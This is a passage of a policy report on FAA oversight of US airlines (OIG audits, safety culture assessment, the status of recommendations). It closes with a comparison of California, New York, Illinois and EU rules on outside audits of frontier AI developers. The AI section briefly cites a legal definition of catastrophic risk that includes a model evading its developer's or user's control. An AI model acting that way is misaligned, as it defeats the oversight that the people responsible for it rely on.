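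In September 2026 the OIG published an audit of the FAA's workforce plans. *The FAA Cannot Define Who Keeps You Alive Up There* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026), a scathing blog post about the audit, reports that the aviation safety plan does not cover gaps in senior positions or in employees' skills. The FAA told the auditors that it completes only the workforce plans the law requires. The auditors also found that the agency could not explain how it manages conflicts of interest when inspectors train with the aerospace companies they regulate.

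The gap in skills directly affects United. A staffing plan that counts inspectors nationally can show that the FAA has too few, but it can miss the loss of a particular skill at one airline. If one of United's two engine inspectors retires and the FAA hires a cabin safety inspector somewhere else, the national total stays the same.

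## Assessing an airline's safety culture

Even a fully staffed FAA office would find it hard to inspect an airline's safety culture, on which its safety management system (SMS) depends. An SMS can deal only with the hazards that people report, and it does little good unless managers pay to fix them. For example, a mechanic might notice that an engine's oil readings are rising but not report it because a colleague was reprimanded for delaying a flight. The airline's SMS would then miss the hazard.

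An inspector who sees few hazard reports in an airline's records may be looking at a weak safety culture or a very safe airline. Other signs are ambiguous too. Inspectors in a later FAA study listed high staff turnover as a sign of a weak culture, but mechanics may also leave because another airline pays more.

### What FAA staff said about Southwest

Of the 46 FAA oversight staff whom DOT OIG interviewed for the Southwest audit, 28 (61 percent), ranging from local inspectors to senior managers, raised concerns about the airline's culture. One said that Southwest's managers would not do something if it cost money, and another said that the airline never seemed to carry out its commitments as written. Others complained that Southwest bypassed the local FAA office and went to headquarters, and that it responded to the agency when it pleased.

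In March 2019 the FAA's associate administrator for aviation safety warned Southwest in writing that a breakdown in its relationship with the mechanics' union cast doubt on the effectiveness of its safety management system (SMS). An FAA investigations branch, responding to a whistleblower's claim that Southwest pressured mechanics not to document faults, wrote that the airline lacked a "Just Safety Culture", which usually means that employees can report honest mistakes without fear of punishment.

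Inspectors had no guidance on how to assess an airline's safety culture or handle concerns about it, and the FAA did not include culture in its oversight of the airline.

### The approval of flights to Hawaii

In June 2017, Southwest told the FAA that it intended to apply for approval for extended operations, which are flights on routes far from any airport where an aircraft could land in an emergency. It needed the approval to fly its twin-engine 737s to Hawaii. According to an OIG investigation that the Department of Transportation forwarded in 2022, Southwest went through two days of tabletop exercises and six validation flights in February 2019. On one flight, the crew diverted to Hilo with a simulated engine failure. At the end of the month, the FAA approved routes up to 180 minutes from a diversion airport.

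FAA managers told the auditors that they could not consider concerns about safety culture in this decision because Southwest otherwise met the technical requirements. Their position is understandable, since an airline that has passed every test has a strong claim to approval, and letting officials refuse it based on their impressions would also let them act on grudges.

But the managers could have acted on the concerns without refusing approval. The FAA's letter to Southwest after the validation flights listed 29 discrepancies and announced six months of extra surveillance of the new operation. Inspectors could have used those months to check whether mechanics on the Hawaii flights felt free to report faults, though they would have needed guidance on how to do this.

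A whistleblower later alleged that the FAA had rushed the certification after the 2018–2019 government shutdown. OIG investigators contacted 34 FAA officials and did not substantiate the claim, although several local employees said they had felt pressure from their division manager to finish. The investigation supports the FAA's view that Southwest met the technical requirements, but it did not address whether the agency should also have considered culture.

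### How much the interviews can show

Southwest said it "adamantly" disagreed with what it called unsubstantiated references to its safety culture, according to Claims Journal's *FAA's Oversight of Southwest Airlines Slammed by Watchdog* (2020). In a statement to Fronteras Desk, the airline said that it had a "culture of compliance" and that any suggestion it would tolerate relaxed standards was unfounded.

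Southwest had a point, since the auditors collected opinions about its culture and did not measure it. They did not explain how they chose the 46 people or report what the other 18 thought, and they did not ask the same questions about another airline. The later FAA study allows a rough comparison. Its 33 participating inspectors said that, on average, 44 percent of the airlines and other businesses they oversaw had concerning safety cultures. They were volunteers and answered a different question, but their replies suggest that Southwest was not unusual in worrying its inspectors.

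Some of the complaints may also reflect the FAA's own problems, since inspectors whose superiors sided with Southwest may well have resented the airline. The Department of Transportation found that senior FAA leaders had mismanaged the Southwest office and interfered with its oversight between 2018 and 2020. Two principal inspectors said a headquarters director had apologised to the airline for the office being too "heavy-handed", without first meeting the office's staff. In *The DOT OIG Report on Safety* (2020), a letter to pilots, the president of the Southwest Airlines Pilots Association called the previous relationship between the airline and the office conflicted and "too cozy at times", and partly blamed disputes between the office's managers and staff.

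The statements also differ in their relevance to safety. The remark about money bears directly on whether the airline put safety ahead of competing goals. Slowness in answering the FAA is weaker evidence, because an airline could be slow out of arrogance and still be careful about safety.

Evidence from mechanics is hard to interpret. According to the pilots' union, mechanics made 21 whistleblower complaints in four years, which Southwest's leaders dismissed as a negotiating tactic. The airline and the mechanics' union were in litigation over labour negotiations at the time, and the pilots' union had its own disagreements with management. Investigators interviewed nearly 30 people in the FAA's Southwest office about a separate allegation that the airline gave mechanics too much work and pressured them to sign off unfinished jobs. They found no definitive evidence, and neither mechanics nor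 inspectors supplied specific incidents.

The handling of pilots' reports under the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) is better evidence, because investigators could check it against case files. The company and union members of the committee that reviewed the reports resisted the FAA's requests for interviews and pushed for quick acceptance. The committee accepted several reports despite evidence that the events involved an intentional disregard for safety. The FAA's own members went along with this, so it reflects badly on the agency too. Altogether, the evidence justified a proper assessment of Southwest's safety culture but was not enough to rate it.

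### Choosing a method

In its eleventh recommendation, DOT OIG asked the FAA to write guidance on how inspectors should evaluate safety culture and how it should affect their decisions. The FAA agreed to do so by 30 September 2020. More than three years later, it published *Safety Culture Assessment by FAA Aviation Safety Inspectors* (Worthington, Gay and colleagues, 2023), a report on three phases of research by FAA staff and contractors.

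In the first phase, the researchers and experienced inspectors considered five methods:

- a separate evaluation based on interviews, using an international protocol
- surveys run by inspectors
- a new SAS checklist only for safety culture
- a new risk indicator in the tool that principal inspectors use for planning
- new answers in the existing SAS checklists

They chose the last because inspectors could use it during routine work with little extra effort. A separate evaluation would need special training and perhaps a special team, so it would happen only occasionally.

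Employees may speak more openly in a confidential interview than during an inspection. To understand the culture of the FAA's own Southwest office, Department of Transportation investigators recommended that an independent outside party interview its staff and keep their identities confidential. The FAA had chosen a provider by July 2022, according to the Office of Special Counsel (2022).

Since 2018, SAS has had a seventh safety attribute, safety ownership, which concerns whether managers and staff understand and show their commitment to safety. An inspector who gives an unfavourable answer to a checklist question must choose one or more reasons for it, called response details. Only one of the existing response details, "lack of safety culture", concerned culture, and no inspector had selected it in the 2018–2021 data that the study examined. The data left out routine performance checklists,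 the most common kind, so inspectors may have selected it there. Still, the data cover the years when most of the staff interviewed about Southwest were worried about its culture.

### The new answers

The researchers' revised checklists keep the original questions but have rewritten reasons under all seven attributes. The questions follow templates with a gap for the name of a process, which probably explains the odd question about the "Accountable Executive process" in the SMS checklist at American. Under safety ownership, an inspector could now record that managers do not show a commitment to safety, or that employees are unwilling to report hazards. Both problems are easier to support with evidence than a general lack of safety culture.

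The table gives the number of reasons in SAS before the research and in the final version, with an example of the new or reworded ones.

| Safety attribute | Before | Final | Example of a new or reworded reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures | 20 | 10 | Staff cannot follow the procedure as written |
| Responsibility | 9 | 9 | Managers stress productivity or profit instead of safety |
| Authority | 9 | 18 | Corrections focus on individuals instead of root causes |
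| Controls | 10 | 8 | Staff ignore a risk control because it is burdensome |
| Interfaces | 7 | 6 | Managers and employees do not communicate |
| Process measurement | 10 | 10 | The airline does not notice that staff skip procedures |
| Safety ownership | 7 | 11 | Employees are unwilling to report hazards |
| Total | 72 | 72 | |

Most of the expansion is under authority, because the researchers wanted to record whether leaders take responsibility for safety. They made room by merging, moving or cutting reasons under procedures. SAS adds up the selected reasons, and principal inspectors use the totals when they judge an airline's risk and plan the next inspections.

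### The test with 33 inspectors

In the second phase, 33 inspectors each read three written scenarios and answered about seven checklist questions per scenario. The scenarios presented a high, medium or low concern about safety culture. For each scenario, the researchers randomly gave the inspector either the old reasons or a draft of the new ones.

In one high-concern scenario, an inspector visits a small airline on a snowy morning. The tractor that pulls the de-icing cart won't start, and the airline's top executive has refused to buy a new one. The captain brushes some snow off the wing and plans to blow off the rest by taxiing fast. In a low-concern scenario, mechanics who lack the right torque wrench borrow one and do the job properly.

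| Level of concern | Reasons selected per question, old list | Reasons selected per question, new list |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2.07 | 3.27 |
| Medium | 1.51 | 1.47 |
| Low | 1.02 | 0.93 |

Inspectors with the new list selected more reasons in the high-concern scenario, and the difference was statistically significant. The list's greater length probably does not explain the increase, because the numbers did not rise in the other two scenarios. The significance test seems to have treated all 231 answers as independent, although each inspector gave seven. If each inspector's answers were always alike, the result would fall short of the usual standard of significance. The true strength of the evidence is somewhere between these two extremes.

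The medium-concern result is less encouraging, because the new list made no difference and real inspectors probably meet doubtful cases more often than executives who openly refuse to pay for de-icing. In the low-concern scenario, which was designed to show no sign of a culture problem, 21 percent of inspectors with the new list recorded that managers did not show a commitment to safety. The same share of those with the old list chose "lack of safety culture". The two groups had only 14 and 19 inspectors, so these figures are imprecise, but they suggest that some inspectors will treat an ordinary lapse as evidence of a bad culture.

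In the high-concern scenario, 56 percent of inspectors with the old list also selected "lack of safety culture", the reason nobody had chosen in the real data. Inspectors could evidently use the old wording when a scenario gave them all the facts. In a real inspection, they may not learn why the tractor is still broken, and they may hesitate to make such a serious charge against an airline they deal with every week. The new wording might reduce that hesitation, but it can't give inspectors the facts they lack.

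The inspectors rated the new list better than the old one for every attribute, with safety ownership highest at 4.67 out of 5. They were volunteers, so they may care more about safety culture than their colleagues do.

### The final version and its use

In the third phase, two senior inspectors and a human factors researcher compared the new reasons with a safety culture model from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which the FAA had chosen to assess its own culture. Working separately, at least two of the three agreed on only 22 of the model's 43 attributes. After discussion, they matched at least one reason to 38. They left out the other five, which include avoiding complacency and learning from experience, because they thought inspectors could not assess them during routine visits.

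The panel also changed the list after the test, so no inspector had tried the final version. It added "tension between company and regulator", for example. Officials would probably have selected this item for Southwest, but it could lead inspectors to record a dispute caused by their own office as a fault in the airline's culture.

The new list does not specify how many reasons, over what period, should concern inspectors, and Worthington and colleagues said the FAA would need further research to set such a threshold. The method therefore does little to meet the second half of the OIG's recommendation, on how culture should affect decisions. A manager with another application like the Hawaii one would have better records of inspectors' concerns but still no rule for acting on them. Inspectors also cannot use the list to record a good or improving culture, although the FAA now asks them in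 its guidance to judge how mature an airline's SMS is.

Two existing FAA courses explain what safety culture is and how to recognise signs of it, but do not teach inspectors how to judge whether a culture is healthy or how to record its faults in SAS. The researchers recommended hands-on practice and a check on how the new answers work once inspectors have them.

In December 2023, the FAA described the method as "poised for future integration" into SAS (FAA 2023), so inspectors were not yet using it almost four years after the Southwest audit. It is unclear whether they have started using it since.

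## What the recommendations changed and how far the findings reach

The FAA did its research on safety culture in response to one of the 40 recommendations in the Inspector General's five audits of single airlines. The agency agreed fully with 29 of the 33 recommendations from the Allegiant, Southwest, American and United audits, and partly with the other four. Agreeing is easy for an agency, so it is more useful to know which recommendations the Inspector General has closed and whether auditors found the same problem at the next airline.

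### Closed and open recommendations

| Audit | Recommendations | Published status |
|---|---|---|
| Allegiant, 2019 | 9 | December 2020: six closed, three open |
| Southwest, 2020 | 11 | December 2020: one closed, ten open. The OIG later closed the one on baggage weights |
| American, 2021 | 7 | October 2021: four resolved but open, three unresolved |
| SkyWest, 2025 | 7 | May 2026: all open |
| United, 2026 | 6 | Issued in February 2026, with an FAA target of the end of the year |

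The first three entries are five or six years old, so the OIG has probably closed more since then.

The FAA moved fairly quickly on Allegiant. DOT OIG's *FAA Needs To Improve Its Oversight To Address Maintenance Issues Impacting Safety* lists six recommendations that the office closed between 23 October and 2 December 2020, within a year of the audit. One requires FAA managers to check that inspectors track the risks recorded in CHAT, the planning tool, until someone has dealt with them. This is sensible, but it would not have caught the engine shutdowns at Allegiant, because inspectors had failed to document those risks consistently. Another requires the national evaluation teams to tell the local office whether the airline is operating at the highest possible degree of safety, the standard in federal law, and how they reached that view.

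The three open recommendations concerned the severity of a violation's outcome, checks that a correction has worked before an inspector closes the case, and training in root cause analysis. The FAA had agreed only in part with one of the nine recommendations, most likely the one on severity, because its policy had deliberately excluded outcomes. It addressed the second in March 2021 by telling principal inspectors to keep cases open until they had validated the correction. As far as public records show, the training recommendation is still open, more than six years after the OIG made it.

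Progress on Southwest was slower. The FAA had promised to finish ten of the 11 recommendations by 30 September 2020. In December, DOT OIG listed only one as closed. It had closed that recommendation, on the 88 used aircraft, in August, four months after the FAA's target. The other nine were overdue. The pandemic may have caused some of the delay, and the FAA may have completed some of the work but not yet documented it to the auditors' satisfaction.

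### The subjects that came back

The next table sorts all 40 recommendations by subject. A few could go under more than one heading.

| Subject | Allegiant | Southwest | American | SkyWest | United |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root cause analysis | 1 | 1 | 2 | – | – |
| Checking corrections before closing a case | 1 | – | 2 | – | – |
| Repeated violations and records of past cases | 2 | – | – | 1 | – |
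| Disagreements among inspectors | 1 | – | – | 1 | – |
| Choosing and recording the response to a violation | 1 | 1 | – | 2 | – |
| Airlines' SMS, risk ratings and data | – | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| FAA staffing and turnover | – | – | – | 1 | 3 |
| Other | 3 | 7 | – | 1 | 2 |

Airlines' safety management systems (SMS) and data are the only subject that appears in four of the five audits. Root cause analysis drops out as a subject after 2021, but it seems more likely that it is still covered under another name than that the FAA solved the problem. One of the SkyWest recommendations is for training in the "comprehensive resolution" of repeated findings, which an office can hardly resolve without knowing their cause.

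Two issues that the OIG had already closed came up again at SkyWest. In November 2020 it accepted that the FAA had a process for settling inspectors' disagreements over how to handle violations, and in early December it accepted new guidance on recurring violations and a way to see past compliance actions in SAS. In 2025 the OIG found that FAA inspectors overseeing SkyWest did not always recognise repeated violations. It also asked the FAA to "reinforce" a structured way of resolving disagreements, with documented escalation and mediation. The word "reinforce" suggests that the process existed but the FAA office was not using it properly. By the time Behm told Congress that inspectors miss chances to deal with root causes when they do not consistently review historical data, the FAA had already built the tool for that review.

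Eleven of the 40 recommendations are for training or for checks that inspectors have received it. Training is easy to agree to and document, but a lack of it may not explain cases like the one at SkyWest, where inspectors knew the guidance and their managers told them to do something else.

The United audit found that the FAA had still not fully implemented the OIG's earlier recommendations on overseeing airlines' SMS, but press accounts differ on which ones were outstanding. Bloomberg Government refers to recommendations made since 2019, which is more plausible than Gizmodo's five "issued in 2019". Gizmodo can't be right if it means the Allegiant report, because the OIG had closed six of that report's nine recommendations. The Southwest and American audits together contain five recommendations on airlines' SMS, which may be the ones Gizmodo meant.

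The FAA has made many of the changes that auditors can check by reading a document, but has done less to enable inspectors to use an airline's own safety data. This is compatible with the OIG's view, reported by Broderick in *Audit Flags Nagging FAA Maintenance Oversight Issues*, that the agency had dealt with most of the issues in the earlier audits.

### What changed at the Southwest office

Two of the most visible changes at Southwest came too early for the published audit to have caused them. The FAA office ended the airline's own conformity inspections in April 2018, three months before the auditors began work. The office got new managers in June 2019, eight months before the report came out. In its reply, printed in the DOT OIG report, the FAA said it had appointed them to help remedy "systemic concerns" about the office's internal and external relationships, and that they were improving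 communication and building trust.

Auditors can influence an agency before they publish. They had been at work for almost a year when the new managers arrived, and FAA officials knew what they were asking about. The link between the audit and the FAA's actions is clearest after the formal briefing of October 2019, when the FAA asked Southwest for more risk assessments of its used aircraft. It is less clear for the compliance action on baggage weights that followed within days, because inspectors had started the underlying checklists in September, before the briefing.

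The FAA's written guidance changed the most, with new rules on root causes, closing cases and the limits of an SMS. The rule against accepting human error as a root cause came ten months after the Allegiant report, but too late for the cases auditors sampled at American, so the 2021 audit can't show whether the rule worked. The SkyWest and United audits are better tests of the new guidance, and their results are mixed at best.

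### The whistleblowers' cases

Employees of the FAA's Southwest office also complained to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent federal agency that receives disclosures from government employees and can require a department to investigate. According to the Office of Special Counsel, they alleged that FAA officials, particularly in the Southwest office, had knowingly allowed the airline to act unsafely with few or no repercussions. The employees had been reporting their concerns to local managers, headquarters and the OIG since 2018. They also alleged that someone had improperly removed or played down some of these concerns, apparently in the OIG's report.

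The Department of Transportation at first delegated the case to the OIG. The FAA's Office of Audit and Evaluation then investigated much of it and found mismanagement and a lack of oversight by managers at both the Southwest office and the headquarters service above it. According to the Department, these problems persisted "despite changes to management and staffing throughout the years", which is a reason for caution about the new managers of June 2019.

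In July 2022 the Special Counsel alerted the President and Congress. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel's announcement, *FAA Rushed Oversight of Accidents Caused by Pilot Error* (2022), emphasised inadequate safety reports on major incidents at Southwest. AVweb's *FAA Admits Lax Oversight Of Southwest Airlines* also mentions an intimidating environment for inspectors and a "cozy" relationship between Southwest's chief executive and a former acting head of the FAA.

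These findings are credible because FAA investigators were criticising their own agency and did not accept all of the whistleblowers' allegations. Their main addition to the OIG's audit concerns interference by senior officials, which the OIG had not examined in depth. Such interference also limits what the recommendations can achieve, because guidance and training do little to help an inspector whose superiors side with the airline.

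The Senate Commerce Committee published its own investigation, based on whistleblowers' accounts, in December 2020. Among many other matters, it criticised the FAA for letting Southwest fly used aircraft in an unknown condition. The Department of Transportation pointed out that the FAA had no chance to review or comment on that report before publication. The FAA had, however, read the OIG's draft audit and agreed with its findings, so the audit is the safer source where the two overlap.

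In its 2022 action plan, the FAA promised to assess the safety culture of its aviation safety staff and how its Voluntary Safety Reporting Program for employees was working. The OIG later recommended an independent survey of inspectors' workloads and the office's culture at the United office, according to Fortune (2026).

### How far the findings reach

The OIG mostly picked airlines that had already raised concerns. An office that oversees a troubled airline is more likely than most to have problems of its own, so the 92 percent failure rate for root causes at American may not hold for the whole industry.

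SkyWest is a partial exception because the OIG cited weaknesses it had found at other airlines, rather than a particular incident at SkyWest, as its reason for the audit. It found problems at SkyWest too, which is some evidence that the trouble extends beyond airlines in the news. But SkyWest is only one airline, and the OIG did not explain why it chose SkyWest over the others.

The auditors also did not study a comparison group, so it is unclear whether an office with a better reputation would have accepted "the mechanic erred" as an explanation less often than American's did. Without one, it is harder to attribute later improvements to the recommendations. If auditors arrive after an unusually bad period, the figures will tend to improve afterwards whatever they recommend. Southwest's baggage errors, for example, were already falling while the OIG was counting them.

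The repetition of findings from one airline to the next is weaker evidence than it appears, because some of it follows from the auditors' method. They went to each new airline with questions that previous audits had suggested. They also tended to report problems, so the number of offices where a process worked well is unknown.

How far a finding applies beyond the offices audited depends largely on its cause. The FAA writes its guidance, its training courses and most of its checklists for the whole country, so the finding that inspectors had no guidance on judging safety culture applied to every airline office, including those the auditors never visited. So did the findings about the wording of the SMS checklist and the rule that let inspectors close a case early. A finding about a 33 percent vacancy rate or a close relationship with one airline's executives describes a particular office.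 Even when a rule is weak everywhere, the harm it does is uncertain, because a good principal inspector may ask the right questions without being told to.

The OIG could have learned more by reading 60 closed cases at each of several randomly chosen offices. It had already selected 26 offices at random for its 2013 survey on safety data. But reading a sample of cases takes far longer than reading a questionnaire, and members of Congress who ask about a particular airline expect an answer about that airline.

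### The safety record

The FAA can answer much of this criticism by pointing to the safety record of the airlines it oversees, which is excellent by historical standards. The death of a Southwest passenger in April 2018 was the first on a US airline in more than nine years. DOT OIG (2021) notes in its summary of the American audit that the airline had not had a fatal accident in nearly two decades. During those years the FAA replaced fixed inspection quotas with risk-based planning and much of its enforcement with cooperation. If either change had been disastrous, accidents would probably have revealed it by now. Southwest made a similar argument in a statement to Fronteras Desk, claiming an "unprecedented safety record", although this was two years after the passenger's death.

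The accident record is much weaker evidence about a single office, because fatal accidents are so rare. Suppose a well-overseen airline has one fatal accident in every 50 million flights, a made-up but plausible rate. A hypothetical airline with 60 aircraft, each making five flights a day, would fly about 1.1 million times in ten years. With good oversight, it would have about a 98 percent chance of no fatal accident in that time. If poor oversight made it ten times as dangerous, the chance would still be about 80 percent.

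| Invented airline | Flights in ten years | Chance of no fatal accident, good oversight | Chance if oversight is poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 aircraft | 1.1 million | 98% | 80% (risk ten times as high) |
| Very large airline | 20 million | 67% | 45% (risk twice as high) |

Even for the very large airline, a clean decade is only about one and a half times as likely under good oversight as under oversight that doubles the risk, which is too little evidence to change most people's minds about an FAA office.

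Southwest's used aircraft illustrate the same point. They made more than 150,000 flights with deficiencies that the FAA's designees had missed, and the audit reports no crash among them. By a standard statistical rule, no accidents in 150,000 flights is consistent with a true accident rate as high as one in 50,000, a thousand times the rate assumed above. The absence of reported crashes therefore shows little more than that the aircraft were not extremely dangerous.

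Pooling all US airlines gives enough flights to detect a large change, but the FAA's inspections are only one of many influences. Aircraft, engines, pilot training and air traffic control have also changed, and airlines have their own strong reasons to avoid a crash. A single accident is equally hard to interpret. The OIG opened its Southwest audit partly because of the fatal engine failure in 2018, but it did not claim that the weaknesses it found had caused the failure. In January 2025 a regional jet flying for American collided with an Army helicopter near Washington, killing 67 people, but the collision doesn't show how well inspectors were checking the airline's maintenance either.

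The OIG's criticism mostly concerns whether the FAA followed its own rules and could show that corrections worked, so it does not depend on the accident rate. To defend its approach with results, the FAA would need to count something more common than crashes, such as the weight errors at Southwest, which both the airline and the OIG could measure and see fall. It could also count how often the same violation returns after an inspector has closed the case. Past compliance actions have been available in SAS since 2020, if the OIG was right to close that recommendation, so the FAA should be able to count repeat violations for every airline, including those that have never attracted a complaint.

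## Rules for outside checks on AI developers' safety processes

An FAA office that doubts an airline's paperwork can send an inspector to the hangar. The American states that have begun to regulate companies training the most capable AI models rely much more on documents. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish a safety framework, a policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from their models. From 2028, Illinois will also require them to hire an outside auditor every year. In the European Union, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself.

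### California and New York

The California Legislature moved first, with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

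The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could become catastrophic, the safeguards that follow, and the risks from using the model inside the company. The developer picks the thresholds, so SB 53 makes a company's promises legally binding without setting how demanding they must be. A company that writes a strict framework therefore takes on more legal risk than one that writes a vague one. The main check on this is publicity, because a developer that materially changes its framework has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

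SB 53's rules on outside checks mostly require disclosure. A large developer has to explain its approach to using third parties to assess risks and, with each new model, disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A company that used none could apparently satisfy both requirements by saying so.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 brought the law close to California's. The two laws now require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely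 with California*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that large developers must comply with their frameworks as well as publish them.

By contrast, New York will have a new office in its Department of Financial Services with the power to make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. It is unclear whether the office could use that power to require audits, which the legislature left out of the act.

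### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The law repeats most of California's definitions. Most of it takes effect in January 2027, and its framework and audit requirements take effect a year later, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

From January 2028, a large developer will have to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the section of the Act that covers frameworks, transparency reports, regular summaries of risk from internal use, and the ban on misleading statements. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the results. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety.

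Suppose a developer's framework commits it to test how well each new model could help someone make a biological weapon, add safeguards to models that score above a threshold, and have a committee approve each release. The auditor would compare the test records, safeguards and committee minutes with the release dates. If the company had released a model a week before the committee met, the auditor would have to describe the deviation if it was material, explain it, give the company's rationale and make any recommendations for improvement. The Act also requires a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority.

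The auditor does not have to judge the score that triggers the safeguards. If the company set that score too high, it could follow its framework and still release a dangerous model, and the auditor could truthfully report that it had "substantially complied". Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. That fairly describes what the audit adds, but the developer still decides what its processes are intended to do.

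On paper, the auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. To protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety, however, the developer may restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read the material on its premises. United set similar conditions for FAA inspectors, though the Illinois auditor has a statutory right to the full material. Some caution is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a company blocks dangerous requests would also help someone trying to evade those blocks. The restrictions will probably hinder the audit less if the auditor can stay longer and technical staff are available to answer questions.

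The state will see less than the auditor. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the Act allows redactions there too. Legislators evidently expected that officials might hold an unredacted copy, because another clause exempts any such copy from freedom of information requests, but they did not clearly give officials a right to demand one.

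The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The penalties apply to failing to publish or report, making false statements, and not following the developer's own framework. The firm's list doesn't mention failing to hire an auditor, but a developer without one would have no audit report to publish and would presumably be liable for that. For the smallest company in the law's top tier, $3 million is at most 0.6 percent of annual revenue.

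A developer can satisfy the Illinois law by complying with a federal regime that the state has designated as equivalent, but only if that regime requires independent audits. Morrison Foerster notes that California and New York set no such condition. If Congress or a federal agency adopted a disclosure rule without audits, Illinois's own requirement would still apply unless the federal government overrode state law.

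### Who may act as an auditor

On 9 September 2026 California enacted two laws that deal with AI auditors instead of developers. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The text on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy (*SB 813*, 2026) gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria and procedures. It sets no deadline for designating the organisations, though a press report said the law requires the state to certify them by that date.

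Applicants must name the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The company under assessment may pay them reasonable market rates if, as in Illinois, the payment does not depend on the outcome. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an organisation for reasons including conflicts of interest, misleading reports and cybersecurity lapses.

No developer has to use one of these organisations, and the office of SB 813's sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, calls the scheme a voluntary framework. The bill does give companies one reason to take part. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive evidence. A company could use the audit to argue that it had taken care, and a plaintiff could presumably use a bad one to argue that it had not.

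According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, an earlier draft would have created a commission to write minimum standards for compliance with California law and advanced safety standards for systems that substantially exceed its requirements. Auditors could then have compared a system with something other than the developer's framework. The enacted version instead requires the agency to consider existing standards and to convene working groups, including safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, to help identify suitable ones.

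The other law, AB 1405, regulates anyone who audits the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct such an audit without registering with the state, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registration mostly requires an auditor to disclose its certifications, a description of its services and its operating procedure, which the state publishes with a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

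The independence rules are more substantial:

- an auditor may not evaluate its own work, such as a control that it designed for the company
- the people doing the audit may not seek or accept a job with the company while they are taking part
- an auditor may not assign anyone whom the company employed in a relevant role during the previous 12 months

The Legislature weakened the rule on auditors taking jobs at the companies they audit. An earlier version barred them from doing so for 12 months after the audit, but the final version lets them join as soon as the work is finished, provided nobody discussed the job beforehand. This is a real gap because few people understand frontier models, and developers are among their most likely employers.

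AB 1405 is stricter than Illinois on one important point. The audit report must describe any part of the subject that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access. An Illinois auditor must report the method and the nature of the information reviewed, which might reveal the same gaps but need not. If a developer let the auditor read its test results but not speak to the staff who ran the tests, a reader of a California report should be able to find that out.

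Illinois developers need auditors from January 2028, a year before California's register of auditors opens, and the Illinois law does not provide for licensing them. Many companies will probably write one framework for all three states, so an auditor hired for Illinois may also be checking compliance with California law and have to register there from 2029.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

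The Commission can demand documents. If those are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer can demonstrate compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to writing a framework, sharing it with the Commission and following it. They also commit to having qualified outside evaluators test their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or the company looked early for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The second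 exception is understandable while there are few evaluators, but it lets the developer judge who is qualified.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | What the developer must do | Outside check | Who picks and pays the checker | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow its own framework | None required | – | – |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Publish and follow its own framework | None required | – | – |
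| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Publish and follow its own framework | Annual audit of compliance | The developer | All necessary materials, with possible limits on notes and copies |
| California SB 813, criteria by 2028 | Nothing | Voluntary, by a state-designated organisation | The developer | Not specified |
| California AB 1405, from 2029 | Nothing | Rules for auditors, with no duty to hire one | Not specified | No right of access, but the auditor must report gaps |
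| EU AI Act | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | The Commission may evaluate a model | The Commission | Documents, the model and, if needed, source code |

None of these rules sets a fixed safety standard, such as a score on a weapons test above which a company may not release a model. The EU comes closest because it requires developers to mitigate systemic risk regardless of what their own frameworks say, so the Commission could find that a company had followed its framework and still done too little. The three American states judge a company against its own framework.

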